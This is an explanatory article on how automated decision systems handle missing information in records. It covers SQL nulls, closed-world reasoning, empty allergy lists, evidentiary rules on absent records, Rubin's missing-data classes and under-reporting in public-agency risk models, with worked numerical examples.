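# How automated decisions misread missing information: blanks in data schemas and the specification failures they cause

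## What a blank in a record can mean

An automated decision is one that a computer program makes, or largely determines, from a stored record about a person. Governments use such programs to allocate benefits and care, hospitals to identify patients at risk, and lenders to grant credit. In 2016 Arkansas introduced one to set the hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. An assessor visited each person and entered answers to a long list of questions, about 60 of which determined the hours. One question concerned foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee.

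In a sense the answer is correct, but the assessor would give the same answer for someone with two healthy feet, so the program could not tell the two people apart. The assessor knew why the answer was "no", but the program never received the reason. Such gaps occur wherever programs work from records, and how a program handles them depends first on how people designed the record.

### Fields, schemas, nulls and defaults

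A record is a set of answers about one person or thing. Each place for an answer is a field, such as date of birth, weight or diabetes. The system's designers decide in advance which fields exist and which values each field permits (a date, a number, yes or no). They may also choose a default, the value the computer fills in when nobody enters one. The fields, permitted values and defaults make up the schema, which limits what anyone can express in a record.

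Arkansas Total Care's *Personal Care Services Request* (2024), a health plan's form separate from the 2016 assessment, shows how permitted values can give one answer two meanings. One line reads "Unable to propel wheelchair without assistance", with boxes for yes and no. Neither answer fits a client who walks and owns no wheelchair. The natural choice is "no", but that is also the right answer for someone who wheels a chair unaided. A nurse could explain the difference in the form's narrative space, but a program that counts only ticked boxes would not use the explanation.

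Many organisations keep their records in relational databases, which store each record as a row of a table and each field as a column. SQL, the language programmers use to query these databases, has a marker, NULL, for a field that holds no value. In *Ghosts in the Data*, a history of how databases handle absence, Orr (2025) stresses that a null is neither zero nor an empty piece of text. A zero under "number of children" means that the person has no children, whereas a null means that the database holds no number.

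If a clerk searches a SQL database for all clients whose diabetes field equals "yes", and then for all clients whose diabetes field does not equal "yes", a client with a null in that field appears on neither list. Both comparisons come out as "unknown", a third truth value beside true and false, and SQL returns only the rows for which the condition is true. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026), which argues for query languages without nulls, expresses this result in algebra. For a table $R$ and a condition $\theta$, the rows that meet the condition combined with the rows that meet its opposite, $\sigma_{\theta}(R) \cup \sigma_{\neg\theta}(R)$, need not equal $R$.

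SQL also treats "unknown" differently in different places. "Unknown" counts as false in a search but as true in a constraint, which is a test that data must pass to enter the database. A client with a null for age therefore passes the test "18 or over" on entry but fails it in a search. So even a properly marked gap can end up as a "no". If an agency pays a supplement to everyone on the clerk's first list, a client with a null for diabetes gets no supplement, just like a client without diabetes.

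The program that uses the record may be a decision rule, which is an instruction a person wrote, such as "if diabetes is yes, add two hours", or it may be a learned model. Developers create a model by running a training procedure on past records to find which combinations of values went with which outcomes. The model then applies those patterns, rather than a written instruction, to a new person's record. Gillis, Guha and colleagues (2025) describe the goal of such systems as learning patterns from a sample of a population and applying them to individuals from that population.

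A person can read a rule's code and see that anything other than "yes" adds no hours, but when a system uses a model, someone else has often decided how to treat blanks at an earlier stage. Many techniques cannot run on missing values, as Orr notes, so practitioners delete the incomplete records or fill the gaps with estimates (imputation). Unless they also mark each gap, the model cannot distinguish the estimates from other numbers.

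### What one blank can stand for

The examples below come from an imaginary home-care agency. In the last case there is not even an empty box to notice.

| What the blank stands for | Example | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| False | The blood test was negative, and the nurse left the diabetes box unticked. | Nothing more; the answer is no. |
| Unknown | A client adopted as a baby cannot say whether either parent had diabetes. | Finding out, if anyone still can. |
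| Never asked | The assessor ran out of time and skipped the page on diabetes. | Asking. |
| Not yet entered | The laboratory confirmed diabetes on Monday; the clerk types results in on Friday. | Waiting. |
| Not applicable | A client without diabetes has no date of diagnosis. | Nothing; there is no date to find. |
| No field for it | The daughter who helps at night is moving away, and the form has no question about relatives. | A change to the schema. |

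A program that treats every blank as a "no" gets the first client right and may, by luck, get the client with the skipped page right too. It gets the client with the Monday result wrong, and if it runs on Thursday, that client can lose hours because of a delay in typing.

Working databases are messier than the table suggests. Aref and colleagues report a survey in which database practitioners used NULL in 23 ways. The most common included "not applicable", "no information whatsoever", "exists but not known at the moment" and plain dirty data. Another use was for a value that staff knew but chose not to store, for instance because it was confidential. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014), a doctoral thesis, gives the example of a school where a null in the "form teacher" field may mean either that the class has a form teacher whose name is missing or that it has no form teacher.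 The head therefore can't count nulls to find out how many classes still need one.

Orr adds a case in which the person could have answered, but the schema had no permitted value for the answer. Databases with a two-valued gender field have used NULL for people whom neither value fits.

Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues (2026), in *A Catalog of Data Errors*, draw a line through this variety by comparing the stored entry with the real world. If the database has a null and a true value exists, the value is missing and the data are at fault. If no true value exists, the fault lies with the schema. The line has practical use, because someone who cleans data can look up a missing hire date, while no amount of looking will produce the foot problems of a person without feet. It also leaves a good deal out. "Unknown", "never asked" and "not yet entered" all fall on the same side of it, though each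 calls for a different response. (Statisticians sort missing values on another principle again, by what makes them go missing.)

### Codd's two marks

Edgar F. Codd, who introduced the relational model in 1970, came to think that databases needed more than one kind of null. His paper "Missing information (applicable and inapplicable) in relational databases" (*SIGMOD Record*, 1986) distinguishes two kinds of missing value, and he proposed a mark for each. An A-mark stands for a value that is missing but applicable, such as an employee's salary that nobody has entered yet. An I-mark stands for one that is missing and inapplicable, such as the name of an unmarried employee's spouse.

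Adding an A-mark to a number gives an A-mark, and adding an I-mark to anything gives an I-mark. Users who want a numeric total anyway can choose a separate substitute value for each mark. Suppose a company adds up its sales commissions. One employee has earned 400, a second sells goods but has no figure on file, and a third works in the canteen and earns no commission. Zero is the right substitute for the third employee but a bad one for the second. With a single null, the company has to use the same substitute for both.

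Under this scheme, the amputee's foot-problems field would hold an I-mark. Codd also observed that a database can sometimes infer from another field that a value is inapplicable. For example, an employee's job type can show that they cannot have a commission. A field for amputation in an assessment could be used the same way. But the designer has to anticipate the case, because in Codd's scheme the designer decides which marks each column permits.

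Codd knew that missing information could be classified in many other ways, but he thought only these two kinds justified general support in database software at the time. His A-mark therefore covers both the skipped page and the untyped laboratory result, and neither mark helps where there is no field. SQL did not adopt the two marks and still has only one NULL. Some health-record standards go further than Codd and provide a list of reasons why a value is missing.

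Aref and colleagues propose the opposite, which is to get rid of nulls. They would split each table until every fact has its own table, so a client whose weight nobody recorded has no row in the table of weights. This removes the odd logic of "unknown" but doesn't recover the reason for the gap. They say the original table, nulls included, can be rebuilt from the separate tables, so those tables cannot contain anything about the missing weight that the original lacked. Somebody still has to record why the weight is missing, and the schema needs somewhere to put the reason.

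### Values that stand in for a gap

People often fill a gap with a placeholder, an ordinary value that by local habit means "no value", instead of leaving a null. They type "Unknown" or "NA" into a text field, 999 or -1 into a numeric one, and 000-000-0000 where a telephone number should go. Staff who know the habit can recognize these values, but a program can't unless somebody has written the habit into it. If three clients' ages are recorded as 70, 80 and 999, someone will notice that the average is 383, but if the placeholder is 99, probably nobody will notice an average of 83.

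Bhadauria and colleagues use the term "disguised missing value" for an entry that falls within its field's permitted range although the information it should represent is missing. In their example, a company makes the tax number compulsory, a new employee has not supplied one, and the record contains 12 345 678 901. The compulsory field was meant to prevent gaps, but it replaced an easily found blank with a number that looks like real data. An entry outside the permitted range, such as -1 for an age, is a lesser problem because a simple check will catch it, provided someone wrote the range into the schema. Disguised missing values also arise when people give false details to protect their privacy, guess, or accept the default.

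A placeholder does more damage in a search than a null. Searches for suppliers in London and for suppliers outside London both omit a supplier whose city is null. If the city is "???", the second search includes the supplier, because "???" differs from "London". Codd used an example of this kind against critics who wanted to replace nulls with default values. He also objected to a commercial database that stored zero for every missing number, arguing that businesses need zero to mean zero.

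### Unrepresented absence and specification failure

An unrepresented absence is one that the schema cannot mark, so nobody can tell from the record whether the answer is "no", "unknown", "never asked" or "does not apply". In one form, the schema provides no way to record a fact about the world, such as that a client has no feet or no wheelchair. In the other, a value is missing from the record and the schema has no way to mark it as missing. A tick-box is theclearest example, because an empty box can mean either "no" or "nobody looked". Adding a null deals with the second form where staff use it, but can leave the first unresolved, as it did with the gender field.

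Whether a blank causes harm depends on what uses the record. Bhadauria and colleagues imagine a company that buys a start-up and copies the new employees into its staff database. The start-up kept no training records, so the new employees have no rows in the table of certificates and receive smaller year-end bonuses, whatever their skills. The payroll software correctly follows its rule, which is to pay for certificates on file. The managers presumably meant to pay for training, and the rule had the same result until the company took on people whose training nobody had recorded.

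This is a specification failure, which means that a system correctly follows its rules or objective, but these do not capture what the people responsible for it meant. The objective is the quantity that developers build or train a system to maximise or minimise. If they train a model to predict which patients will have a diabetes code in their records, its objective concerns the code, while the doctors who use it care about the disease. Specification failures can also have other causes, such as a manager setting a threshold too high, even when the database has no gaps. An unrepresented absence need not cause a specification failure, for instance if a caseworker looks into every empty box before anyone makes a decision.

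Missing data can also stop a system from producing any answer. The economist Catherine Tucker has named this algorithmic exclusion. *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (Tucker, 2025) compares it to a car's navigation system in a tunnel, which loses the signal and so cannot locate the car or give directions. Similarly, a system may be unable to make any prediction about loan applicants without a credit history, formal employment records or a stable address. In a specification failure, by contrast, the navigation system would treat the loss of signal as evidence that the car had stopped, and would keep announcing arrival times on that basis.

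The same gap can lead to exclusion or to a specification failure. In the United States, credit scores have traditionally left out rent. A tenant who has paid on time for ten years may get no score, which is exclusion, or a score that doesn't count those payments, which is a specification failure if the lender wanted to know who pays their bills. Tucker reports that many commercial systems, some of them at firms that credit bureaus own or work closely with, return no prediction when data are missing, without attempting sophisticated imputation, so exclusion is not rare. Tucker's account also mentions the less accurate predictions that people get when a system does impute, which makes the distinction between exclusion and specification failure slightly less clear.

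The two problems differ most in how easily an auditor can find them. Tucker argues that regulators could administer a rule on exclusion fairly easily because missing data are "by nature, observable." A program can detect that an input the model requires is absent. This works for a null in a required field, but not for the invented tax number, a default that nobody changed, or the Arkansas amputee's record, which had an entry in the foot-problems field and would have passed the check.

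## When a missing record is evidence that nothing happened

Reading a blank as "no" is often correct. Someone who looks through an airline's timetable for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse and finds none can conclude that the airline doesn't fly that route. The inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If X had happened, someone would have recorded it here.
2. There is no record of X here.
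3. So X did not happen.

If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Anyone can check the second premise, that X is not recorded, by searching the records, although a hasty search or a disguised missing value can mislead them. The first premise, that X would have been recorded if it had happened, is harder to check because it depends on whether anyone noticed X, had a reason to write it down and had a field to write it in. The record seldom contains that information, so the inference depends almost entirely on what the person or program making it knows or assumes about how the record was created.

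### The closed-world assumption

Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) defined two ways of answering questions from a database. Under the open-world assumption, the system accepts only what it can prove from the stored facts, and everything else remains unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, the system treats any positive fact it cannot prove as false. A program that treats whatever is missing from its records as false is making the closed-world assumption.

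Reiter's example is a school with four teachers, *a* to *d*, and three students, A to C. The database holds four facts: *a* teaches A and B, *b* teaches B, and *c* teaches C. If someone asks who does not teach B, the natural answer is *c* and *d*, and the closed-world assumption gives the same answer. The open-world assumption gives no names, because no stored fact rules out that *c* or *d* teaches B. To get the natural answer under the open-world assumption, the school would also have to store the eight negative facts, such as "*d* does not teach B".

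In larger databases, negative facts far outnumber positive ones. For an airline with 100 flights and 50 cities, there are 245,000 possible statements of the type "flight F goes from city P to city Q". If each flight has one route, 244,900 of them are false. It makes sense to store the 100 true ones and let the computer derive that the rest are false. A timetable works this way, and passengers can assume that an unlisted flight doesn't exist because the airline has to list a flight to sell seats on it.

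Reiter warned that leaving out the negative facts "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If the school doesn't know whether *a* teaches C, it cannot use the convention, because leaving the fact out would mean that *a* does not teach C. He thought that most applications met this requirement. That may have been a fair assumption for the flights and parts inventories in his examples, but it is a much stronger one for people's illnesses.

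In *Negation as Failure*, Clark (1978) described a rule of inference that lets a program infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. Suppose a client of a home-care agency qualifies for night visits if the file contains either a report of a fall or a letter from a doctor. If the program finds neither, it infers that the client does not qualify. Clark showed that such conclusions follow from a "completed" version of the database, in which each "if" becomes "if and only if". The completed version adds the claim that the stored facts and rules cover every case. A programmer who uses negation as failure commits the agency to that claim, whether or not anyone has checked it.

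The textbook chapter *Complete Knowledge Assumption* defends such defaults as a convenience. People describing an electrical circuit find it easier to list only the switches that are up and have the computer treat the others as down. This works only if they know that every switch they leave out is down.

Closed-world reasoning can also contradict the data it starts from. Suppose a hospital letter establishes that a client has either type 1 or type 2 diabetes, but not which. The system can't prove either type, so it concludes that the client has neither, which contradicts the letter. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent database made up of Horn clauses, a restricted form of statement that can't express "either this or that" about two positive facts. Closed-world reasoning can still produce errors in such a database, because it treats any client whose diabetes nobody entered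 as not having diabetes.

### Records that are complete only in part

An airline's timetable is complete only for its own flights. If Air Canada lists no flight to Toulouse, another airline may still have one. *On the Local Closed-World Assumption of Data-Sources*, by Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues, observes that many data sources are complete for only part of their subject, and develops a way to state which part. The home-care agency probably has a full record of its own visits, since it pays its carers by the visit, but it hears about hospital stays only when a relative mentions them. A missing record of a visit should therefore count as "no visit", while a missing record of a hospital stay should count as "unknown".

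The stored facts look the same in both cases, so a program needs separate information about how complete they are. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, test whether language models use that information. They give a model the same facts, rule and question in three versions, changing only the lines that specify how to treat unstated facts and which subjects the facts cover completely. In the open-world version, the correct answer is "unknown" when the facts don't settle the question. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), another evaluation of language models, reports that related benchmarks treat missing support as a reason to abstain or hedge, and that none tests when absence justifies a plain "no". A model that always hedged would be wrong about the timetable, just as a closed-world rule can be wrong about hospital stays.

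### Two readings inside SQL

SQL uses both readings, depending on whether the gap is a null or a missing row. A null in the diabetes field counts as "unknown", which kept the client off both of the clerk's lists. Now suppose the agency keeps diagnoses in a separate table, with one row for each diagnosis. If the clerk asks for all clients who have no diabetes row, the results include a client whom no doctor has examined. SQL doesn't use the third truth value here because there is no null to compare. The designer may have chosen a separate table only to keep storage tidy, but that choice causes the query to treat clients whose diabetes status is unknown as if they didn't have diabetes.

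Many critics find the results of three-valued logic unintuitive and blame it for programmers' mistakes. *Handling SQL Nulls with Two-Valued Logic* (Libkin, 2020) shows that SQL could keep nulls and treat "unknown" as false without losing expressive power. *No More Nulls!* (2023) explains that any comparison involving a null would then return "false".

Equal expressive power means that programmers could still write a query for any result they can get now, but the same query may return different people. In today's SQL, a search for clients for whom "diabetes equals yes" is not true leaves out anyone whose diabetes field is null. Under the two-valued version, the comparison is false for a null, so the search lists that client among the people without diabetes. Libkin found no difference between the versions for many queries, including most of those in two widely used benchmarks. The exceptions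 matter to an office that searches for people who lack something, because the two-valued version can treat a null as a closed-world "no".

### An empty allergy list

A doctor who takes an empty allergy list to mean "no allergies" assumes that someone would have recorded any allergy. *Patient Allergies and Electronic Health Records* (Doyle, 2017) discusses a case in which that assumption was wrong. Doctors ordered a scan with contrast dye for a 40-year-old woman with abdominal pain. The technician found no allergies in her electronic record but still asked whether she had ever reacted badly to contrast. It had once given her hives. Staff gave her medication before the dye, and the scan went ahead safely.

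Investigators later found that a medical assistant had removed the reaction from her list. The assistant did not consider it a "true" allergy and meant to ask where the system stored intolerances, but forgot. Doyle thinks the hives should have counted as an allergy. Although the patient had reported the reaction, her list now looked like that of someone with no history of reactions.

The information can also be elsewhere in the same record. Vallamkonda and Ortega note that allergy details in clinical notes, laboratory results and problem lists often never reach the allergy list. PSNet's *Identifying and reconciling patients' allergy information within the electronic health record* (2022) summarises their study of one hospital, in which staff needed to reconcile allergy information from different places for 37% of the records. The study covered records with active allergy alerts, so the figure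 does not measure how often an empty list is wrong. It does suggest that searching only the list is a poor test of the second premise.

HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, provides codes for why a list is empty. Its *List Empty Reasons* (2024) defines "nil known" as a clinician's judgement, after reasonable investigation, that there is nothing to list, and specifies that a computer should not assert it by default. Other codes mean that nobody asked, that the patient cannot answer (for example, because they are unconscious), that someone withheld the information, or that the work has not started. The list itself stays empty and the code accompanies it, as SMART Health IT's *How does FHIR express uncertainty and negation?* explains.

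A "nil known" code supports the first premise for one patient at one time, because it means somebody looked. But the codes are reliable only if staff use them honestly. If a clinic made staff enter a reason, those in a hurry might choose "nil known" to get past the screen, just as the company in the earlier example filled a compulsory field with an invented tax number.

### How far a blank should shift the odds

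In practice, people record some cases of X and miss others, so the first premise is rarely simply true or false. Bayes' rule gives the inference a probabilistic form. The odds of X after finding no record equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which compares how often a blank occurs with X and without it:

$$\frac{P(X \mid \text{no record})}{P(\text{not } X \mid \text{no record})} = \frac{P(X)}{P(\text{not } X)} \times \frac{P(\text{no record} \mid X)}{P(\text{no record} \mid \text{not } X)}$$

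Suppose 20% of the agency's clients have diabetes, so the prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Suppose also that the agency never records diabetes for someone who doesn't have it, so every client without diabetes has a blank. If the agency records 90% of cases, 10% of clients with diabetes also have a blank. A blank then lowers the odds of diabetes to 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, a probability of 2.4%. If the agency records only 30% of cases, the odds are 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, a probability of 14.9%.

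The same calculation for 1,000 clients, 200 of whom have diabetes, looks like this:

| Share of cases recorded | Clients with diabetes and a blank | Clients without diabetes, all blank | Chance of diabetes given a blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 800 | 0% |
| 90% | 20 | 800 | 2.4% |
| 30% | 140 | 800 | 14.9% |
| 0% | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The first row shows the closed-world assumption. In the last row, where nobody records anything, the blank carries no information and the chance stays at 20%. Most real records fall between the two. An office can find out where its own records fall by checking a sample of files against a better source, as researchers have done for diagnosis codes.

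The chance that a client with a blank has diabetes depends on how common the disease is among clients as well as on the recording rate. If 60% of clients had diabetes, perhaps because a diabetes clinic refers them, a blank would leave a 13% chance even with 90% of cases recorded. False records have a smaller effect here. If the agency wrongly recorded diabetes for 5% of the clients without it, the 2.4% chance would rise to 2.6%, since fewer of the blanks would belong to people without the disease.

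The agency could store these probabilities instead of a "no". *Database Querying under Missing Values Governed by Missingness Mechanisms* (Bertossi, Toumani and Buron, 2026) proposes a database that does something similar, given a model of why values go missing. That model has to come from knowledge about how people filled in the records.

### Absent records as evidence in court

American courts have rules for the same inference. They generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing and offered as proof of what it asserts. The *Federal Rules of Evidence* make an exception for business records, and Rule 803(7) makes another for the absence of a matter from those records. A party may use that absence to prove that the matter did not happen if the organisation regularly kept records of matters of that kind and the opponent does not show that the source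 or other circumstances indicate a lack of trustworthiness.

The first condition closely matches the first premise. The drafters' reasoning, quoted in *Absence Of Business Records*, relies on a record's failure to mention "a matter which would ordinarily be mentioned". In a trial for stealing a rental car, for example, the prosecution can offer testimony that the company's computer shows no rental for the period. UNC School of Government's *Rules 803(7) and 803(10)* gives a similar example, in which a shop employee took goods home and a missing sales receipt can help prove that the employee never rang up the sale. Rule 803(10), which covers public records, also addresses the second premise by requiring testimony or a certificate that a "diligent search" found nothing.

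Meeting these conditions makes the evidence admissible, but the jury can still decide that a clerk forgot to enter the rental. The UNC article includes an example of an absence that proves little. Its author searched for North Carolina criminal appeals that cited either rule and found none, yet remembered using both in practice. Lawyers can use a rule at trial without anyone disputing it on appeal, so appeal decisions are a poor record of how often they use it.

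Under the rules, the side that relies on the missing record has to show that the business regularly kept such records, usually through a witness who knows how it kept them. The other side then has to show any reason to distrust the evidence. Amendments to the rules made this second requirement explicit in 2014, according to the Arizona Supreme Court's *Rules 801(d)(1)(B) and 803 (6)-(8)*.

### When an office has to decide anyway

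A court can exclude weak evidence and still reach a verdict, because the law specifies who loses if nobody proves the point. A benefits office needs a similar rule, because it may have thousands of claims, many without a record, and must still decide what to pay on each. This is the best argument for closed-world rules. An office that never acted on a blank would have to investigate every claim or pay everyone who applied, and either could use up money meant for people in need. On this view, "no record, no supplement" is a rule for deciding under uncertainty, and it can be sensible even when some of the blanks are wrong.

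It follows from this argument that the office needs a default, but not that the default should be "no". If the agency refuses the diabetes supplement whenever the field is blank, clients have to prove that they are ill, and they go without the supplement when they can't. They first have to discover that the record is missing, which a refusal letter may not mention. If the agency pays unless it finds evidence against the claim, it has to do the checking and bear the cost of mistakes. The UK tax authority put the burden on families when it stopped child benefit payments because travel records showed a departure and no return.

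Which default does less harm depends on the odds and on the cost of each mistake. Let $p$ be the chance of diabetes given a blank, $L$ the harm from refusing someone who has it, and $G$ the cost of paying someone who doesn't. Refusing does an expected harm of $pL$ and paying costs $(1-p)G$, so refusal is the cheaper default only if

$$\frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{G}{L}$$

With 90% of cases recorded, the odds are 1 to 40, and refusal does less harm on average unless a wrong refusal is more than 40 times as harmful as a wrong payment. With 30% recorded, that threshold falls to about 6 times. An agency might accept refusal in the first case but not the second, particularly if a client without the extra hours could end up in hospital.

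The opposite default can be just as bad. Doyle cites British studies in which up to 10% of people reported a penicillin allergy, but testing confirmed only about a tenth of those reports. That puts the true rate near 1%, so a hospital that treated every empty list as a penicillin allergy would deny the drug to about 99 people for each one it protected. The technician resolved the uncertainty by asking one question. A benefits office can likewise write to the claimant, or pay provisionally while it checks, whenever the inquiry costs less than the mistakes it prevents.

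A rule that was reasonable when it was written can also become unreasonable for some of the people it covers. Suppose diabetes affects 20% of clients who see a doctor regularly and 20% of those who rarely do, but the agency records 90% of cases in the first group and 30% in the second. If it refused the supplement whenever the record was blank, it would wrongly turn away 20 of every 1,000 clients in the first group and 140 in the second, a difference that an overall recording rate would not show.

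## Rubin's three kinds of missing data and the kind they leave out

The agency has 90% of diabetes cases on record for one group of clients and 30% for the other, which is a standard statistical problem. Since the 1970s statisticians have classified missing values by why they are missing, because the cause determines which corrections work. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) set out conditions under which an analyst can ignore the cause. Until then, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018), analysts had usually assumed that values went missing purely by chance. Rubin showed that a weaker assumption was enough. His paper led to three classes of missing data.

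### Why a pupil's weight might be missing

Mohan and Pearl explain the classes with the example of a school that studies age, gender and obesity. The school has every pupil's age and gender in its files. It knows whether a pupil is obese only if the pupil reports a weight. Let $A$, $G$ and $O$ stand for age, gender and obesity, and let $R$ be 1 if the school has a value for obesity and 0 if that value is missing. $R$ is a missingness indicator, a variable that records whether a value was observed and is separate from the value itself.

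- Missing completely at random (MCAR): $P(R=0 \mid A,G,O) = P(R=0)$. Every pupil is equally likely to have a gap, for instance because some lose their questionnaires by accident.
- Missing at random (MAR): $P(R=0 \mid A,G,O) = P(R=0 \mid A,G)$. The chance of a gap can vary with age or gender, but among pupils of the same age and gender it does not depend on obesity. An example is older teenagers who refuse to report their weight out of rebelliousness.
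- Missing not at random (MNAR): $P(R=0 \mid A,G,O)$ depends on $O$ even among pupils of the same age and gender. This happens if obese pupils are embarrassed and keep their weight to themselves.

The term "missing at random" (MAR) is misleading, because under MAR whether a value is missing can depend strongly on age. In *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (2013), Seaman, Galati and colleagues add that researchers have used the term inconsistently.

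Suppose 10 of the school's 100 younger pupils are obese, as are 30 of its 100 older ones. The true obesity rate is 20%.

| Why answers are missing | Answers the school has | Obese pupils among them | Rate among answers | Rate after adjusting for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all pupils lose the form (MCAR) | 50 younger, 50 older | 5 younger, 15 older | 20% | 20% |
| Half of the older pupils refuse (MAR) | 100 younger, 50 older | 10 younger, 15 older | 16.7% | 20% |
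| Half of the obese pupils refuse (MNAR) | 95 younger, 85 older | 5 younger, 15 older | 11.1% | 11.5% |

Under MCAR, the school can delete the incomplete records and use the rest. The answer is right on average, though less precise than with all 200 pupils. Under MAR, deletion gives too low a rate because older pupils, who are more often obese, are underrepresented among those who answered. Half of the older pupils answered, so the school can correct this by giving each of their answers double weight, which gives 10 + 30 = 40 obese pupils out of 200.

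Imputation also works under MAR because, among people with the same observed values, the missing variable has the same distribution whether or not anyone recorded it (Carpenter and Smuk, 2021, *Missing data*). The school can therefore fill an older pupil's gap by drawing from the answers other older pupils gave. In multiple imputation, an analyst does this several times with different random draws and combines the results, so the final figure reflects the uncertainty about the missing values.

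Under MNAR, weighting and imputation by age both give about 11.5%, because the pupils who answered are less likely to be obese than pupils of the same age who did not. Collecting more data of the same kind would not correct the estimate.

Whether deletion is safe depends on what the analyst wants to know as well as on the class. Carpenter and Smuk show that in a regression, deletion is valid whenever the chance of a complete record does not depend on the outcome, given the explanatory variables. They discuss a combined analysis of five studies of sudden infant death, with 1,472 deaths and 4,679 comparison infants. The designers of three of the studies had chosen in advance not to collect data on alcohol and drug use, so the gaps had nothing to do with which babies died, and the analysts could drop about 60% of the data without biasing the result. The same rule can make deletion safe under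 MNAR. If the school wanted to know how obesity affects blood pressure, and pupils hid their weight regardless of their blood pressure, it could delete the incomplete records.

Analysts who suspect MNAR can run a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under different assumptions about the missing values. In the school's MNAR case, 20 answers are missing. If none of those pupils is obese, the rate is 10%, and if all of them are, it is 20%, so the true rate lies somewhere in that wide range. Such analyses are uncommon even in medicine. Carpenter and Smuk cite a review of 71 papers in leading journals in which 89% had partly missing outcomes and only 21% reported a sensitivity analysis.

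### Drawing the causes as a graph

To decide whether MAR holds, a researcher must judge a statement about conditional probabilities, a task Mohan and Pearl consider taxing if not impossible. *Graphical Models for Inference with Missing Data* (Mohan, Pearl and Tian, 2013) presents missingness graphs, which let the researcher draw the suspected causes instead. Each variable, including $R$, is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. If no arrow leads to $R$, the data are MCAR. An arrow from age to $R$ means they are MAR, and one from obesity means they are MNAR.

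The graph also shows which quantities are recoverable, meaning that some method can estimate them correctly from the incomplete data, given enough of it. If only age affects $R$, then obesity has the same distribution among pupils of a given age whether or not they answered, so

$$P(O) = \sum_a P(O \mid A=a, R=1)\,P(A=a)$$

Everything on the right is available to the school, and this is the calculation that gave 20% in the MAR case.

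Some quantities are recoverable under MNAR too. Suppose the only arrow to $R$ comes from obesity. Obese pupils then hide their weight equally often at every age, so the pupils who admit to being obese have the same mix of ages as all obese pupils. In the MNAR case, 15 of the 20 who admit it are older, or 75%. Of the 160 who report that they are not obese, 70 are older, or 43.75%. The school knows that exactly half of all its pupils are older, so the true obesity rate $p$ must satisfy

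$$0.75\,p + 0.4375\,(1-p) = 0.5$$

The solution is $p = 0.2$, the correct rate, which neither weighting nor imputation could produce. Mohan and Pearl advise analysts with a recoverable MNAR problem to put aside standard software, which assumes MAR, and derive an estimator from the graph. But that estimator relies on the graph being right. If embarrassment grows with age, the graph needs an arrow from age to $R$, and the equation above gives the wrong answer. Analysts often cannot tell from the data which graph is right, so someone has to know how teenagers behave.

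Bertossi and colleagues brought these graphs to databases, and *Databases with Missing Values that are Governed by Missingness Mechanisms* (Bertossi and Toumani, 2026) develops the method further. The method replaces each row with a gap by a block of possible complete rows and uses the graph to give each one a probability. Choosing one row from every block produces a "possible world", a complete version of the database. In one of the paper's examples, a column has five known values, which add up to 3, and three missing ones. Each missing value is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 1/4, which makes 27 possible worlds. The most likely total for the column is 5, at about 28%. SQL's sum function skips nulls and would return 3, which is correct only if all three missing values are 0, a chance of one in eight.

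The number of worlds can grow exponentially with the size of the database, and Bertossi and Toumani prove that exact probabilities are, in general, too hard to compute. They propose basing answers on the worlds whose statistics best match the graph, because a computer can find one in reasonable time.

In their database, every missing value is marked "na" and has a true value that somebody could in principle have recorded. The school example makes the same two assumptions, that a missing answer is visibly missing and that every pupil has a weight. For many records about people, one or both of these assumptions are false.

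### When nobody can see which values are missing

Suppose the school's form has a single box to tick for "obese". In the MNAR case, 20 obese pupils tick the box and 20 leave it empty, as do the 160 pupils who are not obese. The school appears to have 200 answers and an obesity rate of 10%. It cannot work out the range of 10% to 20% because it does not know that any answers are missing.

Rubin's three kinds of missing data leave out under-reporting, in which an unrecorded value appears as an ordinary zero or "no" and nothing marks it as missing. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies this problem in the risk models that public agencies build from administrative records. An American county may have records of mental health treatment paid for by Medicaid but not by private insurers. A privately insured mother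 who has had three hospital stays for mental health treatment then has a zero in her record, just like a mother who has had none. The writer Virginia Eubanks had already criticized the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program for screening reports of child maltreatment, for drawing on data about families who use public services and so directing scrutiny at poorer ones.

Akpinar and colleagues model the problem as

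$$X = Z\,\xi$$

where $Z$ is the true value, $X$ is the recorded value and $\xi$ is 1 if the value reached the record and 0 if it did not. In group $g$, $\xi$ equals 1 with probability $m_g$, the reporting rate. It plays the same role as $R$ in the school, except that nobody sees it. They treat the gaps as MNAR, because the gaps depend on facts, such as who has private insurance, that the model's data leave out.

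In a small example, 800 people are split evenly between groups A and B. Half of each group has had a treatment ($Z=1$) and half has not ($Z=0$). The outcome, say a measure of need, is $10Z$. An agency records every treatment in group A but only half of those in group B, then fits a straight line to predict need from the records.

| Group | True value $Z$ | Recorded value $X$ | People | True need | Predicted need |
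|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 2 |

All 300 people with a recorded treatment have a need of 10. The 500 people with a zero include 100 whose treatment was not recorded, so the average need among the 500 is 2. The fitted line is therefore $2 + 8X$, with a slope of 8 instead of 10. The average prediction is 6 in group A and 4 in group B, although the true average is 5 in both. Over all 800 people the predictions also average 5, so an auditor who compared only the overall averages would find nothing wrong.

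Under-reporting affects this result during estimation, when false zeros in past records distort the line, and again during prediction, when new people from group B also have false zeros. Correcting only the line widens the difference between the groups. If the agency discovered that need is really $10Z$ and applied that formula to its records, the average prediction would be 5 for group A but only 2.5 for group B. The distorted line had partly allowed for the false zeros by predicting 2 for everyone with a zero. Akpinar and colleagues found the same effect in their experiments, where the true coefficients could produce larger disparities than the biased ones.

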